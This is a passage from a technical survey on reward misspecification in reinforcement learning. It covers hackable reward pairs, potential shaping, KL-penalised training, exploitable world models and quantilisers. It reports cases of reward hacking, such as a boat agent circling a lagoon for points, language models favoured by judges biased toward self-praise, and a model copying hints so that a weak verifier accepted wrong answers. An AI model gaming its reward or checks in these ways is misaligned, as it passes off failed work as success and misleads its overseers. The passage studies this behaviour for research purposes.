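The proof starts from the fact that every state has at least one truly optimal action, so in every state the inequality becomes an equality for at least one action. $\Psi(s)$ is therefore the largest value of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for the observed reward, in which the best return from a state is the largest available sum of the next reward and the discounted best return from the next state. The equation has only one solution, so $\Psi(s)$ must be the highest observed return available from $s$. The actions that reach equality are then the optimal actions for the observed reward, and by assumption they are also the truly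 optimal ones. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions, the highest observed return from each state serves as $\Psi$.

In the example with the 0.2 bonus, set $\Psi$ to 1.1 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 at the goal. From state 2, entering the goal gives 1, which equals $\Psi$, and going back gives slightly less, $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$. With the 0.9 bonus, the required equalities hold only if $\Psi$ is 1.8 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Going back then gives $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$, which is more than 1 and breaks the inequality, so no $\Psi$ meets all the conditions.

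Rearranging the condition makes it easier to see what it permits. The expected observed reward of an action must have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\hat R(s,a,s')\big]=\Psi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\Psi(s')\big]-f(s,a),$$

where $f$ is zero for truly optimal actions and positive for all others. The terms in $\Psi$ are potential shaping with $\Phi=-\Psi$. Apart from shaping, then, a reward with the right optimal policies is simply a fine on every wrong action, and the fines can be of any size. The true reward has this form too, and its fines are what each wrong action really costs. In the example, going back from state 2 carries a fine of 0.19 under the true reward. A bonus of $b$ changes this to $0.19-0.9b$, so the fine falls to 0.01 when $b$ is 0.2 and becomes a reward of 0.62 for the wrong action when $b$ is 0.9. The tipping point is a bonus of about 0.21.

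The condition as stated requires the optimal actions to match in every state, including those the agent never enters. Skalse and colleagues also give a version for people who care only about what the agent does from its starting state. This version requires a match only in the states that truly optimal policies visit. Rewards in other states can vary a great deal, but not so much that leaving the visited states becomes attractive.

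Work on exploration in 2025 used this extra freedom. Designers sometimes add a bonus for exploring to the task reward, which can change which policies are optimal. Earlier methods converted the bonus to potential form, which makes its discounted total independent of the agent's actions. Researchers found these methods effectively unsuitable for long tasks that need a lot of exploration, and developed a conversion that lets the total depend on the agent's actions but still preserves the optimal policies. With it, agents made better use of the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards. Other researchers that year kept using potential shaping and found that the scale and offset of the potentials affect how well it helps an agent learn, depending on the agent's initial estimates and on the reward. An agent may therefore be slow to find an optimal policy even when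 shaping preserves it.

### The weaker condition for containment

The condition of Skalse and colleagues is easy to adapt to containment, which is all a user needs for zero regret. The inequality stays the same, but equality may hold only at truly optimal actions and must hold at one or more of them in each state.

The same proof works. Equality still occurs at least once in every state, so $\Psi$ is still the best observed return, and the actions that reach equality are still those optimal for the observed reward. All of them are optimal for the true reward, though they may no longer include every action that is. Equality must be required at least once per state because otherwise one could set $\Psi$ to a large enough constant and the inequality would hold for any reward.

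In terms of fines, the three standards that concern optimal policies compare as follows, where "optimal" means optimal in every state.

| Standard | Fines on truly optimal actions | Fines on other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Same optimal policies | all zero | all positive |
| Containment | zero for at least one action in each state | all positive |
| Overlap | zero for at least one action in each state | zero or positive |

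Overlap allows all the fines to be zero, so a constant reward shares an optimal policy with every reward. Containment allows the observed reward to fine some good actions, as long as it fines every bad action and leaves at least one good action unfined in each state.

Containment can arise unintentionally when a program infers a reward from demonstrations. The program may be built on the assumption that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action, so that any action missing from the demonstrations is treated as worse. But a real demonstrator may, out of habit, always choose the same one of two equally good routes, and the learned reward then penalizes the other. Skalse and colleagues regard this mistake as mild for someone who only wants a good policy, because the learned reward does not make any suboptimal action optimal.

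Skalse and colleagues also use their results to work out which kinds of data are enough to learn a reward with the right optimal policies. One common kind is comparisons, in which people pick the better of two behaviours. Suppose people make mistakes more often when the two behaviours are close in value, in exactly the pattern built into the learning program. With unlimited data, the program then recovers a reward with the right optimal policies for that environment. Comparisons without any mistakes can be insufficient, because they show which outcome is better but not by how much. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0.6 and a gamble earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the safe action is better on average. A learned reward of 0.4 for the safe action would fit perfect comparisons of the three outcomes just as well, but it would make the gamble better. The positive result therefore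 depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

### A cone of rewards for each policy

These conditions can be described geometrically. In the earlier three-state example, where the agent goes to A, B or C and stays there, the three rewards can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Going to A is optimal wherever A's coordinate is at least as large as the other two. This region is a cone, because multiplying a point in it by a positive number or adding two of its points gives another point in it. B and C have cones of their own. The three cones fill the space and meet along the line where all three rewards are equal.

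The true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 lie inside A's cone. The observed rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 are some distance away but lie in the same cone, so A remains optimal. Rewards of 1, 0.6 and 1.2 lie in C's cone. Rewards of 1, 0.6 and 1 lie on the boundary between the two cones, where both A and C are optimal.

The same picture holds in any finite environment. Fix a policy that takes one definite action in each state. By the formula with fines, the rewards that make it optimal are those with no fine on its own actions and fines of zero or more on the rest. Adding two such rewards adds their fines, and scaling a reward scales its fines, so these rewards form a cone. Potential shaping moves a reward parallel to all the walls at once, which is why it can never take a reward out of its cone. Containment holds when every cone that contains the observed reward belongs to a truly optimal policy. (How far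 a reward lies from the nearest wall determines how large an error it can survive.)

If two observed rewards both make a certain policy optimal, so does their average. But adding two errors that are harmless separately can change which policy is optimal. Suppose two engineers each give the looping agent a bonus of 0.2 for moving to state 2. Either bonus alone leaves finishing optimal. Together they total 0.4, which is above the threshold where looping becomes optimal, so looping returns about 2.1 and finishing only 1.3. Engineers who use only potential shaping avoid this problem, because the sum of two shaping terms is another shaping term.

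### When the environment changes

The exact condition applies to one set of transitions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that satisfies it in one environment can be worthless in another, even if the two environments differ only slightly. This matters when an agent is trained in a simulator and then used in the real world.

The argument concerns rewards that depend on the next state. Such a reward affects the value of an action only through its average over the possible next states. Suppose that in training an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and that the true reward is 0 either way. An observed reward of 50 for landing in X and $-50$ for landing in Y has the same average, so every policy has the same return under both rewards. After deployment, the action leads to X 60 percent of the time. Its true reward is still 0, but its average observed reward is now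 $0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 50 = 10$. Replacing 50 with another number in both observed rewards could produce any average.

The theorem generalises this to any true reward, any two transition functions, and any target values for the actions in each state. Some observed reward has the same averages as the true reward under the first transition function, and has the target averages under the second for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. The proof solves two linear equations for each such action, one for each transition function. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions over the next states are never multiples of each other.

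The theorem establishes that data from the first environment can't rule out rewards that go wrong in this way, but it doesn't imply that a learned reward will be one of them. Training on the first environment alone doesn't favor the values 50 and $-50$ over 0 and 0. Still, any confidence that a learned reward will avoid the problem has to come from something else, such as the tendencies of the learning method or data from several environments.

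It also relies on the reward depending on the next state. If the reward depends only on the present state and the action, averaging over next states leaves nothing to redistribute, and Skalse and colleagues note that this source of ambiguity disappears. A change of environment can still make a harmless corruption harmful. The 0.2 bonus depends only on the state and the action, yet it became harmful when the goal was made harder to enter, because that change altered the values of states and the fine of 0.01 was too small to offset the difference.

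### When training penalises departure from a reference policy

Developers of language models often do not look for the policy with the highest reward. They start from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from it. In this setting a prompt $x$ plays the part of the state and a whole answer $y$ the part of the action. If the penalty is $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, then the best policy for a reward $r$ is

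$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

Agreement is much harder to achieve when the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) assume that the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. They prove that two rewards then have the same optimal policy under the penalty if and only if, for every prompt, the gap in reward between any two answers is the same under both.

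The proof takes one line. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another cancels the normalising constant and leaves

$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(z\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,z)}{\tau}\right),$$

so the policy reveals every reward difference exactly. The only harmless corruption adds the same amount to all the answers to a given prompt. A grader that is generous to everyone on easy questions changes nothing. One that gives extra credit for length changes the optimum wherever the possible answers differ in length.

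With the penalty, even doubling the reward changes the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to two answers, with rewards 1 and 0 and $\tau=1$. The optimal policy then gives the better answer with probability 0.73. Doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 raises that probability to 0.88. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give the better answer every time under either reward.

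The two cases differ because an unpenalised optimal policy never takes a fined action, so the size of the fine has no effect on it. A penalised optimal policy takes every action with nonzero probability, and each probability depends on the size of the fine. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with many steps, where the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. The optimal policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt is the one-step form of potential shaping.

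The lemma is less damaging to penalised training than it sounds, because its standard is strict. A policy that gives the better answer with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73 counts as a failure of agreement, although it earns more true reward. Small changes in the reward also produce only small changes in the probabilities, whereas the unpenalised optimum can jump from one policy to another when a tie breaks. The standard also fits the usual data well. Developers commonly train the reward on human comparisons, using a model in which the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $z$ depends only on $r(x,y)-r(x,z)$. Correct preference probabilities for every pair would therefore determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the penalised optimum.

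### Recognising a harmless change without knowing the optimum

Checking the exact condition in a known environment requires knowing which actions are optimal under the true reward. Anyone who knew that could give the agent the right policy directly, without training it. Skalse and Abate trace work on this kind of condition back to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell on inferring rewards from an optimal policy. This requirement is not a problem in that setting because a demonstrator supplies the optimal actions, but a designer worried about a faulty reward usually has no such demonstrator.

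Showing that the condition fails can take much less knowledge than showing that it holds, because one bad policy that earns more observed reward than any good policy is enough. OpenAI's researchers did not need to know the fastest route around the CoastRunners course to see that circling in the lagoon scored more points than any normal finish.

A designer can prove agreement without knowing the optimal actions if the corruption has a recognisable form. If the designer knows what was added to the reward, and it is potential shaping, then the optimal policies stay the same, whatever they are. Multiplying all rewards by one positive number also preserves the optimal policies, which is why some random errors do no harm on average. In penalised training, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt preserves them too.

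Jenner and colleagues give a test for the potential form that compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end, such as right then up and up then right on a grid. A potential shaping term has the same discounted total on both routes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 for each step to the right fails the test, because it is worth 1 if that step comes first and 0.9 if it comes second. If any two first steps from the same state can be followed by second steps that lead to a common state, a term that passes for every such pair of routes must be potential shaping. The test requires knowing the added term and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities or what good behaviour is.

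This helps most with changes that designers make deliberately, because faults rarely have the right form. Suppose the household robot's shower has a true reward of 0 and the short circuit raises it to 1 on every step the robot stays there. For this to be potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.9, the shower would need a potential 10 below that of the rooms around it. Stepping in would then have to carry a penalty of 9, equal to the discounted value of all the false reward the robot could collect by staying forever. The short circuit adds the false reward without this penalty, so it is not potential shaping.

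## The case that agreement on the best policy is not enough

The conditions in the previous section matter if training produces an optimal policy, but it rarely does. Training starts from some policy, makes many small changes that tend to raise the observed return, and stops when progress stalls or the budget runs out. In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues therefore assume nothing about the route training takes or where it ends. They ask whether moving from one available policy to another could ever raise the observed return while lowering the true return.

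An agent's true return can fall as its observed return rises, even when the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies. In the three-state example, suppose the observed rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.6. Going to A is still the only optimal policy, but C now ranks above B. If an agent that has learned to go to B then discovers C and switches to it, its observed return rises from 0 to 6 while its true return falls from 6 to 0.

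Better optimisation can also suddenly produce very different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

In language models trained in 2026, the two returns diverged partway through training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs in which a second model judged the answers with a known bias, such as giving higher scores to answers that praise themselves. In the runs where hacking occurred, the observed reward kept rising after a certain step while a reward without the bias fell or levelled off. The timing of that step varied widely between runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports the same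 pattern in clinical counselling and creative writing, where the learned reward rose steadily but scores on separate quality tests began to drop.

### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise the two rewards are unhackable. Two policies may have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other without making the rewards hackable.

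An unhackable pair of rewards is uninteresting if both rewards rank all policies the same way, or if at least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A trivial observed reward gives the agent no incentive to choose a worse policy or a better one. Designers would like a nontrivial observed reward that is safe to optimise even though it leaves out some of what they care about.

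Skalse and colleagues call one such case a simplification. The observed reward simplifies the true one if it keeps every tie, never reverses a strict preference, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie.

The main illustration is a robot that can clean any combination of the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true rewards are (1, 1, 1) but the designers leave out the kitchen, so the observed rewards are (1, 1, 0). This pair is unhackable if the robot doesn't randomize its choice of rooms. A plan with a higher observed return than another must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. The other plan can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so its true return can equal the first plan's but not exceed it.

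Leaving out the bedroom as well gives (1, 0, 0), which is hackable. Cleaning only the attic has an observed and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has an observed return of 0 and a true return of 2.

Giving every room the same observed reward can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true rewards. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, observed rewards of 1 for each room are unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same observed rewards are hackable, because the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5 but earn twice the kitchen's observed reward.

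Skalse and colleagues suggest that an omission is roughly safe if the things left out together matter less than any single thing that remains, but this isn't quite enough. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 0.8, the kitchen matters least. Yet leaving it out makes the bedroom look better than the attic and kitchen together, which are actually worth 1.8. The paper's appendix concludes that there is no obvious simple rule, and that one has to check that the omission doesn't reverse the order of any two sets of rooms.

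The robot example also shows that unhackability is broader than simplification. Under the true rewards of (1, 1, 1), cleaning the attic alone ties with cleaning the kitchen alone. The observed rewards of (1, 1, 0) break that tie, so they don't simplify the true reward, although the pair is unhackable. True rewards of (1, 2, 4) do have a simplification. They give all eight plans different returns, from 0 to 7. Setting the attic's reward to 0 gives (0, 2, 4), which merges the plans into four tied pairs without reversing the order of any two plans.

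### Why randomising removes the middle ground

These omissions are safe only if the robot doesn't choose its rooms at random. Suppose the true rewards are (1, 1, 1) and the observed rewards are (1, 1, 0), where the 0 is for the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten has an expected observed return of 0.9 and an expected true return of 1.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the observed return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1, so the pair of rewards is hackable once random choices are allowed.

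Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way.

The proof is easiest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then commit to one of two policies. An unhackable pair must share at least one best policy. Among the policies that are best under $R_1$, the one with the highest return under $R_2$ is also best under $R_2$. Any policy that did better under $R_2$ would do worse under $R_1$, which would make the pair hackable. By the same argument, the pair shares a worst policy.

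Suppose a lottery follows the shared best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the shared worst policy otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, its return under each reward rises steadily from the lowest value to the highest. Any other policy therefore ties with one lottery under $R_1$, at $\lambda=\alpha$, and one under $R_2$, at $\lambda=\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the lottery halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be equal for every policy, and the two rankings are the same.

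In the three-state example, the true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, and the observed rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Going to B ties with the $\lambda=0.6$ mixture under the true reward and with the $\lambda=0.5$ mixture under the observed reward. The $\lambda=0.55$ mixture from the first section falls between these two, so B has a higher value than it under the true reward and a lower value under the observed reward.

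This argument doesn't work for policies without memory. An agent with memory can toss a coin once in a corridor and then always go left or always go right. Without memory, it has to toss again at each step, so it wanders back and forth and its visit counts are different. For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues rely on the fact that return is linear in visit counts.

They consider any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities. They prove that such small changes can move the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. If the visit counts move by $v$, the return under a reward $R$ changes by $\langle R,v\rangle$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the parts of the two rewards that lie along the allowed directions. Neither is zero if the rewards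 are non-trivial. Then choose the direction

$$v=\frac{r_1}{\lVert r_1\rVert}-\frac{r_2}{\lVert r_2\rVert}.$$

If $\theta$ is the angle between $r_1$ and $r_2$, a step along $v$ changes the two returns in proportion to

$$\langle r_1,v\rangle=\lVert r_1\rVert(1-\cos\theta),\qquad \langle r_2,v\rangle=-\lVert r_2\rVert(1-\cos\theta).$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the first return rises and the second falls, so the pair is hackable. If $\theta$ is zero, $r_2$ is a positive multiple of $r_1$. Because the returns are linear, both rewards then rank all the policies in the set in the same order, including those far from the starting point.

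Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies alike in an environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution over next states that leaves each action's average reward unchanged. A designer who needs an identical ranking can therefore make only these changes to the true reward, and none of them allows leaving out something that matters. By contrast, a reward that only needs the right optimal policies can penalize wrong actions by any amount.

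### Near the optimum the problem gets smaller but does not go away

The bad pairs can remain even after excluding policies that no competent algorithm would produce. Skalse and colleagues consider two such restrictions. One keeps only policies whose return is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. The other keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take some action with probability at least $\delta$, where $\delta$ is below 1. The theorem applies to both sets because each contains an open set. In a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse adds that it also applies to the set of policies sufficiently close to a given base policy.

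The three-state example, again with observed rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, shows why. One agent goes to B one time in a thousand and to A otherwise. It falls short of the best true return by 0.004 and of the best observed return by 0.005. Another agent goes to C 0.45 times in a thousand and to A otherwise, and it falls short by 0.0045 under both rewards. The first agent is better under the true reward but looks worse under the observed one, although both agents are nearly optimal and nearly deterministic. The two rewards would still rank the agents differently if both probabilities were a million times smaller.

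It would also divide the amount at stake by a million. In this example, an agent whose observed return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best also has a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the observed rewards are 1, 0 and 0.6, which puts B and C in the wrong order, the true shortfall is still at most 2.5 times the observed one. So the corollary rules out a perfect ranking near a shared optimum, but it doesn't show that near-optimal agents lose much. The case against relying on the optimum is much stronger for agents that stop far from it.

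### When only finitely many policies are available

An agent limited to a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, can't make the small adjustments that the proof relies on. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward on such a set, there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but ranks the policies differently.

The original statement required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough and adds the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every difference in return is a fixed multiple of the difference in return between two of the policies. A second reward can only keep the sign of that difference, reverse it or make the difference zero, so it ranks the policies in the same order, in reverse order or all equal. The simplest case is a set of two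 policies. The paper describes the correction as minor because few realistic sets of policies fail the condition.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. This reverses every strict preference, and each must become a tie before it reverses. At the first new tie, the reward has lost a strict preference but hasn't yet reversed any. The extra condition guarantees a path along which the reward never becomes trivial.

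The three deterministic policies go to A, B or C, and their true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0. Raising B's reward until it ties with A gives 1, 1 and 0, and lowering it until it ties with C gives 1, 0 and 0. Both of these new reward functions are simplifications of the true reward and are unhackable with respect to it. Raising B's reward above 1, to 1.1 for example, would rank B above A.

Observed rewards of 1, 0 and 0 make A the only optimal choice, so containment holds. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, B is also optimal, so the agent may go there, with a regret of 4. An unhackable pair always shares an optimal policy, which guarantees overlap but not containment. Neither standard is simply a stronger version of the other, because containment protects an agent that reaches the observed optimum, while unhackability protects one that is still improving.

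Simplifications need more than unhackable pairs do, because they must keep all the existing ties. Let $D$ be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of the available policies differ. Let $E$ be the number of independent directions that separate policies with equal true returns. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

$$E\le D-2.$$

Each independent tie removes one dimension from the space of rewards that could serve, which leaves $D-E$. If only one dimension is left, the candidates are multiples of the true reward, and these keep the ranking, reverse it or erase it. With two or more dimensions, there is room to turn the reward towards its negative without passing through zero, and the first new tie gives a simplification. (Skalse and colleagues define the dimension by counting independent visit-count vectors rather than differences between them. Taken literally,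 that gives a number one too high and would promise a simplification for a set of two policies. Counting differences avoids this and agrees with the paper's own worked example.)

In the three-state example, $D$ is 2. The true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 produce no ties, so $E$ is 0 and the condition only just holds. Simplifying the rewards to 1, 0 and 0 makes B and C tie, which raises $E$ to 1, and the only further simplification is then the trivial one. The paper's worked example has two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of those policies, and any reward that makes three of them tie makes the fourth tie as well.

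Some infinite sets of policies also allow simplifications, provided they contain no open set. Suppose the agent can go to A, or choose between B and C with any probabilities, but can't mix A with anything. Observed rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and C are then still unhackable. If the agent could also mix A and C equally, the pair would be hackable again, because that policy has a lower true return than going to B (5 against 6) but a higher observed return (0.5 against 0).

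In a summary, Skalse doubts that the finite result will help much in practice, because it essentially relies on a change to the true reward that is too small to reverse the order of any two policies in the finite set. An environment with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies. Their returns are packed so closely together that the reward usually can't change much before two policies swap ranks.

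### Errors in the agent's model of the world

Some agents build a model of how the environment responds to their actions, often called a world model, and use it to plan. Such an agent can choose badly even with the correct reward if its model predicts the wrong consequences for its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackability to this case. Two transition models are exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, one policy has a higher return than another under the first model and a lower return under the second.

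The impossibility result extends to this setting. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. As before, restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid this result.

The proof has to be different because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Changing the probability of one transition changes how often the agent reaches every later state. Return is always a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so it is smooth enough for the paper to study through its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the gradients of the two returns point in different directions at some policy, a small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. If they point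 in the same direction throughout an open set, the two returns rank all policies alike. Since this argument doesn't depend on what makes the returns differ, it also proves the theorem about rewards.

The gradient argument is also useful for neural networks. A network usually has far fewer weights than a large environment has states, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set, and the theorem may not apply. But if some small change to the weights raises the observed return and lowers the true one, the policies before and after are still a hackable pair.

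Two other results about rewards have no counterpart for world models:

- Finite sets of policies no longer guarantee a safe but different model. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns a reward at every step, one never does, and a third earns it in only one of two states. The third comes between the other two under every possible transition model, so no two models rank the three differently. (This is hardly bad news for a designer, because no error in the model can put these policies in the wrong order.)
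- The two problems don't translate into each other in both directions. Given an exploitable pair of transition models, one can construct a second reward that is hackable with the original. But if two rewards depend only on the action and not on the state, they can be hackable even though changing the transitions makes no difference to the two policies involved.

The paper also offers a weaker standard that is possible to meet. It calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each puts the returns more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference, for any state and action, in the probability that the two models give to any set of next states. No $\varepsilon$-exploitation is possible if the effective planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

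$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1$, the maximum reward for one step, an error of $\delta=0.01$ allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps requires an error of about 0.0001. The proof bounds the difference between a single policy's returns under the two models, then applies that bound to both policies in the pair. Within the safe horizon, an agent that follows the wrong model can still choose the worse of two policies, but it loses less than $2\varepsilon$.

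### The objection that the definition is too strict

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call unhackability "clearly too restrictive", because hardly any reward that people write or learn will rank all policies correctly. They prefer a definition that compares the trained policy with a reference policy. They also point out that training on the negative of the true reward would lower the true return, but few people would call this reward hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable stand-in for what the designers wanted.

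Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and they attribute most of the problem to its symmetry. Two rewards are hackable if one policy has a better true return than another but a worse observed return. Harm comes from moving from the truly better policy to the one with the better observed return. But the definition also counts cases in which training would never find the truly better policy. Their example is an agent that learns to wash dishes. Solving climate change would earn it little observed reward and a great deal of true reward, which makes the two rewards hackable, but there is no need to worry that training would move the agent from solving climate change to washing dishes.

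One reply is that training can sometimes reach good policies with low observed returns. A simple one may turn up early, and its good behaviour may persuade the designers to trust the reward. Further optimisation then leads away from it. In CoastRunners, this could have happened to an agent that had first learned to finish the race, since it could still have scored more points in the lagoon. Considering only sequences of policies whose observed return keeps rising does not solve the problem. If the observed and true rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, moving from the truly better policy to the worse one is already such a sequence.

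The theorem shows that a bad step exists, but it doesn't show that training will take it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training does take the bad step in one common setting. A program called a verifier accepts or rejects a language model's answers, and the model earns a reward of 1 for each accepted answer. The verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that it accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The true return is then $p(1-q)$, the probability of a correct answer. If training follows the gradient of $p$ exactly, the true return falls while the observed return rises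 whenever

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. On the left is the loss from accepted answers becoming worse, and on the right is the gain from more answers being accepted.

In small simulated problems, the outcome depended on the policy at the start of training. When half the answers accepted at the start were wrong, correctness fell throughout. When 30 percent were wrong, it rose and then fell. When 10 percent were wrong, correctness and acceptance both improved. The verifier accepted wrong answers in all three cases, so the rewards were all hackable, but correctness fell in only two of the runs.

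Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct. A model that always answered correctly would also have earned the maximum reward, so the verifier's reward and the true reward shared an optimal policy. The experiment was designed to make copying the hint easy, so it shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

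Skalse and colleagues propose several ways to make the definition less strict. One could ignore disagreements that reduce true return only slightly, count how many pairs of policies the observed reward puts in the wrong order, or weight each pair by how likely it is to come up in training. The last option comes closest to what a designer wants to know, but it requires a theory of which policies training is likely to reach.

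They warn against drawing strong practical conclusions, but argue that if the true reward expresses everything people value, a reward designed for a narrow task or learned from human judgements will almost always be hackable with respect to it. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

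## The case for limiting optimisation instead of seeking agreement

Even if almost every reward that people can write is hackable, designers can still limit how strongly an agent optimises it. A reward may rank ordinary behaviour well and go wrong only at the extremes, which is where full optimisation leads. Some researchers therefore restrict the agent instead of changing the reward. They might have it choose at random among good options, stop its training early, or keep it close to a policy that people already know. These restrictions come with guarantees, but each guarantee requires the designer to know something about the corruption.

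### Choosing at random among high-scoring options

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2016, and Everitt and colleagues adapted it to corrupt rewards. Their agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there.

They analyse it under the assumptions that defeated both Bayesian agents, so at most $q$ of the $|S|$ states are corrupt and at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them have a true reward of $\delta$ or more. (For simplicity, all states here count as risky.) The pool therefore has about $(1-\delta)|S|$ members or more. In the worst case $q$ of them are corrupt and worth nothing, while the rest are worth at least $\delta$. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so with $\varepsilon=q/|S|$ the long-run regret per step is at most

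$$1-\delta\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\Big)=x+\frac{\varepsilon}{x}-\varepsilon,\qquad x=1-\delta.$$

(Corruption can also shrink the pool by making good states look bad. But a corrupt state that does this can't also pose as a good one, and the bound still holds.)

The term $x$ is the cost of accepting lower rewards, and $\varepsilon/x$ is the risk of landing in a corrupt state. Lowering the threshold raises the first and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest at $x=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which gives

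$$\text{regret per step}\;\le\;1-\big(1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)^2.$$

If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 for 1 percent and 0.53 for 10 percent, so it is useful only when corruption is rare.

In the earlier example with 100 states, the observed rewards run from 0.01 to 1 and the true rewards of the top and bottom states are swapped. An agent that maximises the observed reward has a regret of 0.99. With two corrupt states, the formula sets the threshold at about 0.86, which leaves a pool of 15 states. One is the corrupt top state, and the other 14 have true rewards that match their observed rewards. The quantiliser earns an average true reward of 0.864 per step, for a regret of about 0.14.

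Ordinary random exploration doesn't give this protection. Many learning algorithms occasionally take a random action, or choose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. With ten actions, a random action leads to the corrupt state nine times in ten, and choosing by estimated value also favours that state. A quantiliser with a threshold of one half or less chooses each state half the time, because it randomises over states rather than actions.

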